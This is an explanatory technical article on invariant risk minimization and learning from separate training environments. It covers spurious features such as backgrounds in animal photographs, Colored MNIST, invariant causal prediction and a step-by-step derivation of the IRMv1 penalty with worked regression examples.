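# Learning from separate training environments: invariant risk minimization and the partitioning of pooled data

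## Why models fail in new conditions, and what a training environment is

Learning from multiple environments is a machine learning approach that keeps training data separated by the conditions under which they were collected. A training method can then compare the groups and look for patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually called IRM. The ordinary practice is to merge and shuffle all the data before training, which works well when later inputs resemble the training data but often works badly when they do not.

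### Ordinary training and the assumption behind it

In supervised learning a program receives examples, each an input x with a label y, and searches for a function f that predicts the label from the input. The input may be a photograph and the label "cow" or "camel". A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores how wrong the prediction is on one example. The aim is a low risk, which is the expected loss over everything the model could meet:

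R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this expectation, because nobody knows the distribution that produces the examples. Practitioners therefore minimize the average loss on the n examples they have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the function with the lowest average error on the training set, as a substitute for the one with the lowest expected error on the distribution the data came from. Ordinary training of a neural network classifier is a form of ERM. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, and that a second fixed distribution gives the label for each input. If the training set is also large relative to the richness of the set of functions being searched, then low training error implies, with high probability, low error on new examples,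 but only if they come from the same distributions.

The assumption that training and test examples come independently from one distribution is abbreviated iid. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students, one of whom remembers a professor calling this assumption "the big lie in machine learning".

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose someone collects photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network trained on these pictures reaches a low error but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Arjovsky and colleagues based this thought experiment on a real demonstration. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It recognized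 a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

Beery and colleagues then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, so each camera's background hardly changes from picture to picture. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on new pictures from those locations and from nine others in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the full background contributed to the errors, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Lighting and camera angle also vary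 between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences.

A classifier may come to rely on the background because it predicts the label better than the animal does in the training data, or because both predict it well enough and training tends towards whichever is easier to pick up. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that a large green texture is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give a case where the problem did not show up in the training error at all. They pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. ERM produced a network that classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On test images it was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations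 of bird and background (the worst-group accuracy). Presumably the network had memorized the exceptions and used the background for the rest.

Larger models with broader training do better in new conditions, though unevenly. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites an older experiment on Canadian park photographs in which the best model was right 95.6% of the time in places where it had trained and 68.7% of the time elsewhere. Fergus's own classifiers for British wildlife, which start from a large pretrained network, correctly identified about 90% of images from contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the training archive, with some species merged. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a large species-recognition model, at 546 camera traps without training it on the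 individual sites. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

Jeon and colleagues also found that conditions at a single site drift as seasons change and animals move. On 20 of the camera traps, simply training the model further on a site's past images lowered average accuracy on its future images from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method, which corrected for rare species among other things, raised accuracy to 82.2%, so drift was only part of the problem.

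Some of the most dramatic reported failures have several causes. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a model adapted to African camera-trap images fell from 84.77% accuracy to 16.17% on American ones, but the two continents also have different animals. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading features directly, using 124 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of such a feature, for example an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. All 15 vision-language models tested scored below the 40.7% that guessing would give, against 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. Low scores were to be expected because the questions were selected from one model's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure how common the failure is. It does show that broad pretraining had not removed the failure from these models, which date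 from 2025 or earlier.

### Environments, and what shuffling removes

An environment, or domain, is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions and treated as samples from one probability distribution. Environments may differ by place, period, hospital or measuring instrument. Environment e supplies pairs (xᵢᵉ, yᵢᵉ) drawn from a distribution P(Xᵉ, Yᵉ). The distribution of these variables may differ between environments. An environment label records which environment an example came from. Pooled data are data merged from several environments, with those labels lost or ignored.

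A spurious feature, such as the grass in the cow photographs, is one whose relation to the label changes from one environment to another. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration, so whether a feature counts as invariant depends on which environments we consider. If every photograph came from Alpine farms, grass could pass for an invariant feature of cows, and we would need an environment where grass and cows were related differently to see that it is spurious.

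Statisticians use "spurious" differently. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the usual scientific meaning, a correlation that is not causal. Its example is tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. A non-causal correlation that held in every environment would be spurious in that sense but invariant in the sense used for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues hope the two senses of "spurious" mostly coincide, because they expect causal relations to be the stable ones.

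Their version of the cow example has two environments. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on grass; in the second, from another country, 90% do. This ten-point difference is the evidence that grass is an unreliable cue. Pooling equal numbers of cows from each environment hides the difference, because 85% of the pooled cows stand on grass, as they would if both environments were at 85%, or one at 70% and the other at 100%. Splitting the pool at random does not recover the difference, since each half will again have about 85% of its cows on grass.

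MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has been a standard test of image classifiers for decades, deliberately mixes data from two groups of writers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released its digits as a training set written by about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high-school students. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reports that the students' digits were substantially harder to classify, and that the creators of MNIST wanted training and test sets that resembled each other. They put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then filled the rest of both sets with employees' digits. No writer appears in both sets (Wagstaff, 2025, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*), so MNIST still tests a model on unfamiliar handwriting,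 but it no longer tests whether a model trained only on employees' digits can classify students' digits.

The recipe was sensible for comparing classifiers under the iid assumption, but it lost information about what changes between writers, and MNIST did not keep the writers' identities either. Yadav and Bottou recovered them about 25 years later by matching each image to its NIST original. Wagstaff gives an example of how the identities can help. A scrawled last digit that could be a 5 or a 9 is easier to read if you know that the same person wrote a clear 9 two places earlier.

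The order of the MNIST training file preserved a trace of this division. Students' digits alternate with employees' digits through most of the file, so an image's position was a rough, unintended environment label. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the file before training, which removes that label too.

### What a method may see before the test

Domain adaptation and domain generalization differ in what data the method has during training. In domain adaptation, it has labelled data from one or more environments and some data, typically unlabelled, from the environment where the model will work. In domain generalization, it has labelled data from several environments but none from the test environment. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes the same distinction. IRM belongs to domain generalization, which is the harder problem. Gulrajani and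 Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observe that without test data, a method has to assume that something stays the same between the training environments and the new one. Methods differ in what they assume stays the same.

A related technique, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group in the training data instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues form the groups by combining the class label with a known spurious feature, so one group might be waterbirds on land.

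### Colored MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues built an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which they knew that the spurious feature was colour. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped it with probability 25% to get the final label that the model must predict. They coloured images with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but swapped the colours in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

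A classifier could go by shape alone or by colour alone, and the recipe fixes how often each would be right:

| Rule | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The pooled figure for colour holds if the training environments are equal in size. In any other mixture it would fall between 80% and 90%, still above the figure for shape.

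A network that sees both colour and shape gets its lowest error on the pooled data by following colour every time. The label flips and colour swaps are independent, so colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of cases, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. When the two disagree, colour is therefore right almost twice as often as shape, and shape can only make the classifier more or less confident. Training on the first environment alone would not help, because colour is right 80% of the time there and shape 75%.

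The correlation reverses in the test set. The rule that was right 85% of the time in training is now right 10% of the time, while the neglected shape rule would still have scored 75%. A real network trained with ERM scored 17.1%, close to the first rule's 10%. ERM worked correctly in finding the best rule for the pooled distribution, but the test images come from a different distribution.

Colored MNIST is deliberately hard for ERM. Without the 25% of flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a rule based on shape would also have the lowest training error. Arjovsky and colleagues concede through their two students that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when human annotators label images almost without error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven image datasets in which the environment changes the relation between image and label.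 In the other six, it mainly changes how the images look. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore evidence that a method can discard a feature whose relation to the label changes, but only weakly suggests that the method will help on photographs.

The table still contains the information a better method would need. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Anyone with the environment labels can see this difference, but the average error on the pooled data does not show it. How can a training procedure use environments when they are known? When the data are already pooled, as in most datasets, can a useful division be recovered by hand, which some researchers call "unshuffling", or by an algorithm that has only the pooled examples?

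## What it means for a predictor to be invariant

A method that keeps environments apart needs a goal other than low average error on the pooled data. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for the lowest possible error in the worst environment, including environments that nobody has sampled yet. If ℰ_all is the set of all environments the model could meet, and Rᵉ(f) is the risk of the function f in environment e, the quantity to minimize is

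R_OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f) over all e in ℰ_all

where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. The training environments are only a small part of ℰ_all, so nobody can compute this maximum from data. A training procedure needs a property that it can check in the environments it has and that gives some reason to expect low error in the others. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariance.

### One classifier for every environment

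Suppose a predictor has two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so f(x) = w(Φ(x)). In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it. The predictor is invariant if the same w is optimal in every environment:

w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

In other words, if two people each trained a classifier on these features, using unlimited data from different environments, they could end up with the same classifier.

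For the usual loss functions the condition has a simpler form. Take all the examples with the same feature value h, and let c be the classifier's answer for them. Under squared error the expected loss is Var(Y | h) + (E[Y | h] − c)², which is smallest when c = E[Y | h]. Under cross-entropy, with labels 0 and 1, let q be the probability of label 1 among these examples. The expected loss is −q log c − (1 − q) log(1 − c), which is smallest when c = q, and q is again the expected label. The best classifier therefore answers with the expected label in both cases, and a predictor can be invariant only if

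E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of environments and every h that occurs in both. In Colored MNIST, colour fails this test and the shape of the digit passes it.

Some useless representations also satisfy the invariance condition. One that maps every image to the same value satisfies it whenever the average label is the same in every environment, though it carries no information about individual images. The condition also doesn't restrict feature values that occur in only one environment. If each hospital printed its own mark on its X-rays, a representation that kept the whole image would never produce the same value in two hospitals, so it would satisfy the condition automatically. IRM therefore also minimizes training error, and its practical version uses a very simple classifier.

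### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the definition with three numerical variables:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero. The arrows show what causes what: X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. One can think of X₂ as a gauge that reads Y with a small error. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, with one training environment where σ² = 10 and another where σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

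| Y regressed on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½). Regressing Y on both variables gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. The error in X₂ as a measurement of Y has variance 1 in both environments, so it matters less when Y varies more, and the best weight on X₂ rises. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments.

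That regression is also by far the least accurate in training. Its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because it cannot predict the noise in Y. The regression on both variables has errors of 0.91 and 0.95. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes the general point that a system that models the true process behind the data can have a higher training error than one that models spurious correlations.

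The case for X₁ depends on which environments ℰ_all contains. Arjovsky and colleagues let new environments replace the equations for X₁ and X₂ with anything, and let the noise in Y vary up to a fixed maximum. The gauge could then be stuck at a million or any larger value, so a linear predictor that puts any weight on X₂ has an unlimited worst-case error. The rule "predict X₁" is the only linear rule with a finite worst case, and its error never exceeds the maximum noise variance.

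### Invariant causal prediction

The invariant rule in this example uses the cause of Y but not its effect. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already used this connection between invariance and causation to look for causes. If an experimenter changes other variables but does not act directly on Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same. So if the distribution of Y given some set of variables changes, that set cannot be the full set of direct causes.

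Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), assumes that some set S* of the input variables satisfies

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

in every environment. The coefficients γ are the same everywhere and are nonzero only for variables in S*. The noise εᵉ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the variables in S*. The inputs themselves may have any distribution. The direct causes of Y satisfy these conditions in a linear model if no environment interferes with Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

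For every subset of the input variables, ICP regresses Y on the subset and tests whether the coefficients and the leftover errors agree across environments. It outputs only the variables that appear in every subset that passed. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the output contains no variables outside S* with probability at least 95%, because such a variable can appear only if the test rejects S*.

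This guarantee makes the method conservative. With a single environment, even the empty subset passes, so the output is empty. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, observe that the output is often empty with several environments too. This can happen when two variables carry nearly the same information, because a subset containing one and a subset containing the other may both pass but share no variables.

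On the X₁–Y–X₂ example, ICP rejects every subset, given enough data. The regression on X₁ has the right coefficient in both environments, but its errors have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only the expected label to stay the same. Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, also fix the expected label given the stable variables and only put an upper bound on the label's variance. Fixing only the expected label seems the better premise for prediction, because the amount of noise does not affect the best rule under squared error.

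ICP does not extend to images, partly because it searches every subset of the variables. There are 2ᵖ subsets of p variables, which is about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Wu and colleagues avoid the full search by estimating the probability that each variable belongs to the invariant set, and they applied this method to gene data with 6,169 variables. A faster search would still not help with photographs, because the same pixel can show part of a cow in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the animal. As Arjovsky and colleagues put it, the causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, so a method has to learn features that correspond to those things before it can test those features for invariance.

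### Three alternatives on the same example

Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the regression that would be best at σ² = 15. This regression is a good compromise between the training environments, and it relies almost entirely on the gauge, X₂, which has a weight of 0.938.

Another option is to minimize the error in the worst training environment, as group DRO does when the groups are environments. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ the error is

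σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

This never falls as σ² rises, so the environment with σ² = 20 is always the worst, and the method simply fits that environment. It puts slightly more weight on the gauge than pooling does:

| Predictor | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error at σ² = 10 | Error at σ² = 20 | Error at σ² = 10 with the gauge stuck at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
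| Pooled | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.92 | 0.96 | about 8,800 |
| Worst training environment | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | about 9,100 |

Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) warn in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the noisiest environment can dominate in this way under squared error. One of their remedies is to subtract from each environment's error the lowest error achievable there. In this example, that lowers the weight on the gauge only slightly, to 0.934.

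Freni and colleagues also show the limits of what such methods guarantee. The error on a mixture of environments is a weighted average of the errors in each, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Minimizing the worst training error therefore protects against every mixture of the training environments. The guarantee does not cover an environment where a gauge is stuck if the gauge worked in all the training environments, because that environment is not a mixture of them. But the guarantee does not require invariant features to exist, so it still applies where the premise of IRM is false.

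Many domain adaptation methods look for features whose distribution is the same in all environments. No useful linear feature qualifies here. The variance of aX₁ + bX₂ is σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a and b are both zero. Matching distributions can also hurt accuracy when only the label frequencies change. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that label 1 makes up half of the examples in one environment and 90% in another. If matching forces the classifier to predict label 1 half the time in both, it is right on at most 60% of the second environment's examples (the paper says 20%, apparently by mistake). A classifier trained on the first environment without matching would have worked in the second.

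Some methods match the distribution of the features across environments separately for each label. In the X₁–Y–X₂ example, they would choose the wrong variable, X₂. Given Y, the gauge reading X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1 in both environments, so its distribution matches. The variance of X₁ given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, so its distribution does not. Yet this kind of matching is sometimes right. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates a theorem by Veitch and others about predictors whose output would not change if an example had come from a different source. When the label causes the features, such a predictor's output is independent of the source among examples with the same label. When the features cause the label, and the data were not selected in a way that links label and source, the output is independent of the source overall. The right thing to match therefore depends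 on the direction of cause and effect, which cannot be assumed.

### When invariance gives robustness

Arjovsky and colleagues rely on two premises. The first is that the expected label given its direct causes is the same in every environment. If that holds, and the noise stays within bounds, the predictor that uses only the direct causes of the label has the lowest worst-case risk. The second is that the training environments differ enough to show which features are spurious.

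Medical testing is a simple case where the process that produces the label changes. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90% of people with a disease and for 90% of people without it. A positive result then means a 50% chance of having the disease in a population where 10% of people have it, and a 90% chance in one where half do, so the test result fails the invariance condition. A predictor that ignores the test also fails, because the share of people with the disease differs. No invariant predictor exists for these two populations, although the test works identically in both. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) studies problems like this, where the distribution of the outcome may change and only the way of measuring it stays fixed.

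An unrecorded cause can undo the benefit even if the causal process doesn't change. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that causal predictors can then do worse than ERM, because they discard features that carry information about the missing cause. Suppose the noise in Y is the effect of something nobody recorded, and the noise's average rises by 5 in a new environment with σ² = 10. The rule "predict X₁" is then too low by 5 on average, and its squared error rises from 10 to 35. The pooled predictor also uses the gauge, which lets it account for most of the change, and its squared error is about 1.02.

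Invariance also depends on how the data are divided. If someone split one of these datasets into examples with positive and negative gauge readings, the relation between X₁ and Y would differ between the two parts. At σ² = 10 and X₁ = 0, the expected value of Y would be about 2.4 in the positive part and −2.4 in the negative part. Peters and colleagues allow splits on a variable that Y does not influence, such as something that happened earlier, but the gauge reading doesn't qualify because Y influences it.

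IRM also assumes that one representation works for every environment. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (Gu, Liao and Cai, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that record the same condition under different coding systems. Two similar patients can then have very different records, even if illness leads to the same outcomes in both hospitals. The paper's method lets the map from records to underlying factors differ between environments, and uses additional labels to align the factors that appear differently in each environment's records.

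The second premise fails most plainly when the environments are identical. With σ² = 10 in both, all the regressions in the example have matching coefficients, and a method that picks the most accurate one will pick the regression that relies on the gauge. Environments can also differ in ways that don't help identify the causes. Peters and colleagues construct a case where Y is the sum of two causes, A and B, plus noise, and B normally equals −A plus noise. Holding A at zero in one experiment and B at zero in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty subset passes, so ICP identifies neither cause. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, and Peters and colleagues prove that in some linear models a single intervention on the right variable is enough to identify every cause.

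The number of environments a method needs depends on the assumptions. In the linear guarantee for IRM, it grows with the number of features. Gu and colleagues need only two environments for their linear model, provided that everything that can vary does vary between them. Wu and colleagues prove that their method converges on the invariant variables faster when the environments differ more, so a few very different environments may be more useful than many similar ones.

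Even when both premises hold, an invariant predictor helps only against certain changes. If σ² alone changes and the gauge keeps working, the predictor fitted to the worst training environment is more accurate than the invariant rule, "predict X₁", at every σ² above 0.91, even far beyond the training range. At σ² = 400, its error is about 1.8, while the invariant rule's is 400. The fitted predictor is therefore the better choice for someone who expects the gauge to keep working.

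## The objective of invariant risk minimization, step by step

Someone who cannot count on the gauge needs a training procedure that arrives at the rule "predict X₁" even when nobody knows which variable is the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues first state IRM as a constrained optimization problem:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w
subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

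The sum is the ordinary training error added up over the training environments, and the constraint is the invariance condition for those environments. A solution therefore has the lowest total training error of all the invariant predictors.

The problem nests one optimization inside another: the outer one searches for a representation Φ, and the inner one finds the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment. Checking a single Φ would require training a classifier to completion in every environment, and neural network training changes Φ thousands of times, so the check would have to be repeated after each change. The constraint also requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment. With a finite number of examples, the best classifiers in two environments almost never match exactly, so hardly any useful representation would satisfy it.

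A related problem is computationally hard even with unlimited data. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that, even when the covariances of two environments are known exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in every case in time polynomial in the number of variables. The theorem concerns choosing among given variables, so it does not directly cover learned representations, but it is a reason to expect approximations.

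### From a constraint to a penalty

The approximation that Arjovsky and colleagues propose is IRMv1. They derive it in several steps, and the first is to replace the constraint by a penalty:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)]

Here D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and the number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. Gradient descent can minimize this sum if D changes smoothly with Φ and w.

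For a linear classifier and squared error, the best classifier in environment e is wᵉ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY], with the expectations taken in that environment. The squared distance between w and wᵉ is an obvious but bad choice for D, because it can increase as the representation approaches the invariant solution. Take the X₁–Y–X₂ example, with the representation (X₁, cX₂) and the classifier w = (1, 0). The number c controls how much of the gauge reading X₂ gets into the representation, and the invariant solution is c = 0. For any other c, the regression undoes the scaling. At σ² = 10 the best classifier is (0.091, 0.909/c). Its second entry grows without limit as c shrinks toward 0, and so does its distance from w.

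The remedy is to avoid the matrix inversion. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations of least squares, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so D can measure how badly w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

This is zero exactly when w is optimal in environment e. At σ² = 10, the two measures behave very differently as c approaches the solution:

| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
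|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance rises more and more steeply as c approaches 0, then drops to zero at c = 0, where the representation no longer includes the gauge. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even severe regularization of the regression did not fix this. The violation of the normal equations, by contrast, is 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches 0.

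### Why the classifier can be the number 1

A training procedure could remove nearly all of the new penalty by rescaling, without changing the predictor. Dividing all the features by 100 and multiplying the classifier by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it makes the violation 100 times smaller and its square 10,000 times smaller.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w in advance. This costs nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any change in w. For linear models they go further and prove that w can be a single number. Let v be the vector of weights that the whole predictor puts on the inputs. Some representation makes v an invariant predictor if and only if

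vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every e

when the risks are convex and differentiable. One direction of the proof is short. If w is optimal on top of Φ, then no small move within the set of predictors that Φ allows can lower the risk, so the gradient is perpendicular to that set. The vector v belongs to the set, so the gradient is perpendicular to v. In the other direction, if v is perpendicular to all the gradients, the predictor's own output can serve as a one-number representation, with w = 1 as the best classifier in every environment.

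The expression vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) is the rate at which the error in environment e changes when all predictions are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. Under squared error, its square is four times the violation of the normal equations, and the factor of four can go into λ. Unlike the normal equations, this rate exists for any differentiable loss and for a nonlinear Φ as well. The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ

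Φ is now the entire predictor, and the "classifier" w is a dummy fixed at 1. If the network has several outputs, the same dummy multiplies all of them, and the penalty is still one squared derivative per environment. A positive derivative means that the predictions in that environment are too large or too confident, and a negative one means that they are too cautious. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) explains that a zero derivative guarantees that w = 1 is optimal, because the risk is convex in w, and that the two nested optimizations have become one. IRMv1 is still the most widely used implementation of IRM, according to *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems.

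### The penalty on the worked example

For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ in the X₁–Y–X₂ example, the derivative is

2[σ²((a + b)² + b² − a − 2b) + b²]

With the two training environments, σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, this gives:

| Predictor | Derivative at σ² = 10 | Derivative at σ² = 20 | Sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ with coefficient 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Pooled regression on X₂ (coefficient 60/62) | +0.62 | −0.62 | 1.94 |
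| Pooled regression on both | +0.59 | −0.59 | 1.88 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In each pooled regression, the derivatives from the two environments cancel because least squares has already chosen the best scale for both together, so ERM makes no further adjustment. The predictions from X₂ are slightly too large where σ² = 10 and slightly too small where σ² = 20. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so these opposite errors in scale no longer cancel.

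Two environments are enough to leave only the rule "predict X₁" and the predictor that is always zero with no penalty. If the derivative is zero at both values of σ², subtracting one equation from the other shows that (a + b)² + b² − a − 2b must be zero, and then b² must be zero too. With b = 0, the first condition becomes a² = a, so a is either 1 or 0.

The zero predictor and X₁ both have zero penalty, but the zero predictor has a total error of 60, against 30 for X₁, so the full objective is lower for X₁ at every λ. A gradient-based search can still get stuck at the zero predictor. For predictors of the form aX₁, the penalty is 2,000a²(1 − a)², which rises to 125 at a = ½ and returns to zero at a = 1. With λ = 1,000, a search that starts near zero would have to cross a barrier of 125,000 to reduce the error by 30. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the objective is non-convex and sensitive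 to initialization.

### How large the penalty weight has to be

The penalty on the gauge turns out to be weak near the invariant solution. If the weight on X₁ adjusts to compensate, a small weight b on the gauge costs a penalty of only about 0.8b⁴, while it lowers the total error by about 60b. A little reliance on the gauge therefore pays at any finite λ. Minimizing the objective numerically gives the following solutions, where the last column repeats the earlier test with a gauge stuck at 100:

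| λ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error at σ² = 10 with the gauge stuck at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | about 8,800 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | about 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.24 | about 560 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | about 40 |

When λ is large, increasing it a thousandfold makes the weight on the gauge only about ten times smaller. The short demonstration program in Arjovsky and colleagues' appendix multiplies the error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000.

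Colored MNIST also needs a large λ. With cross-entropy, the derivative is the average of z(p − y), where z is the network's output in log-odds, p is the corresponding probability of label 1, and y is the true label. The best rule for the pooled data combines colour and shape. Its derivatives in the two training environments are +0.058 and −0.058, so its total penalty is about 0.0067. Its cross-entropy, summed over both environments, is 0.71, against 1.12 for the best rule that uses shape alone. The shape rule has no penalty, but its objective is lower than the pooled rule's only when λ exceeds about 62.

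Practitioners use much larger values of λ. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chose λ from values between 10,000 and 100,000 when it repeated the Colored MNIST experiment. Following the original setup, it applied the large penalty only after 190 training steps. A penalty that large from the first step could hold the network near the zero predictor, so it makes sense to let the network learn something useful first, although the timing then becomes another setting to choose.

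More penalty does not always mean a gradual retreat from spurious features. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, expand several training objectives around the zero predictor. For one feature with weight β, write the squared-error risk as a constant − cβ + qβ²/2. The derivative with respect to the dummy classifier is then −cβ + qβ², and its square is

c²β² − 2cqβ³ + q²β⁴

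When c and β are positive, the middle term is negative, so the penalty can rise, fall and rise again as the weight grows, like the barrier along X₁ above. Wang and colleagues predict that reliance on a spurious feature can move up and down as λ increases and can drop suddenly when λ is large. They found non-monotonic paths in simple two-layer linear models and small neural networks. Someone who tests only a few values of λ could easily misjudge the method.

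The penalty also causes difficulty with single examples. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that under logistic regression the penalty multiplies an example's usual gradient by a factor that depends on the current prediction. With a large λ, this keeps predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. The factor can also become negative, so training may alternately lower and raise the loss on the same example. Arjovsky and colleagues wrote on their paper's web page, last edited in April 2022, that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they thought it too early to give up.

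### Estimating the penalty from small batches

Neural network training estimates gradients from small random batches of examples. The error term is an average, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The penalty is the square of an average, and squaring a noisy estimate makes it too large on average. If g is the derivative for one example and a batch contains n independent examples, the expected square of the batch average is

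(E[g])² + Var(g)/n

At σ² = 10, the rule "predict X₁" has a true average derivative of zero, but g has variance 400. With batches of 100 examples, the naive estimate of the penalty would average 4 in this environment and 16 in the other. The true total penalty of the pooled regression on X₂ is 0.78, so the noise could easily hide the difference between the two rules' penalties.

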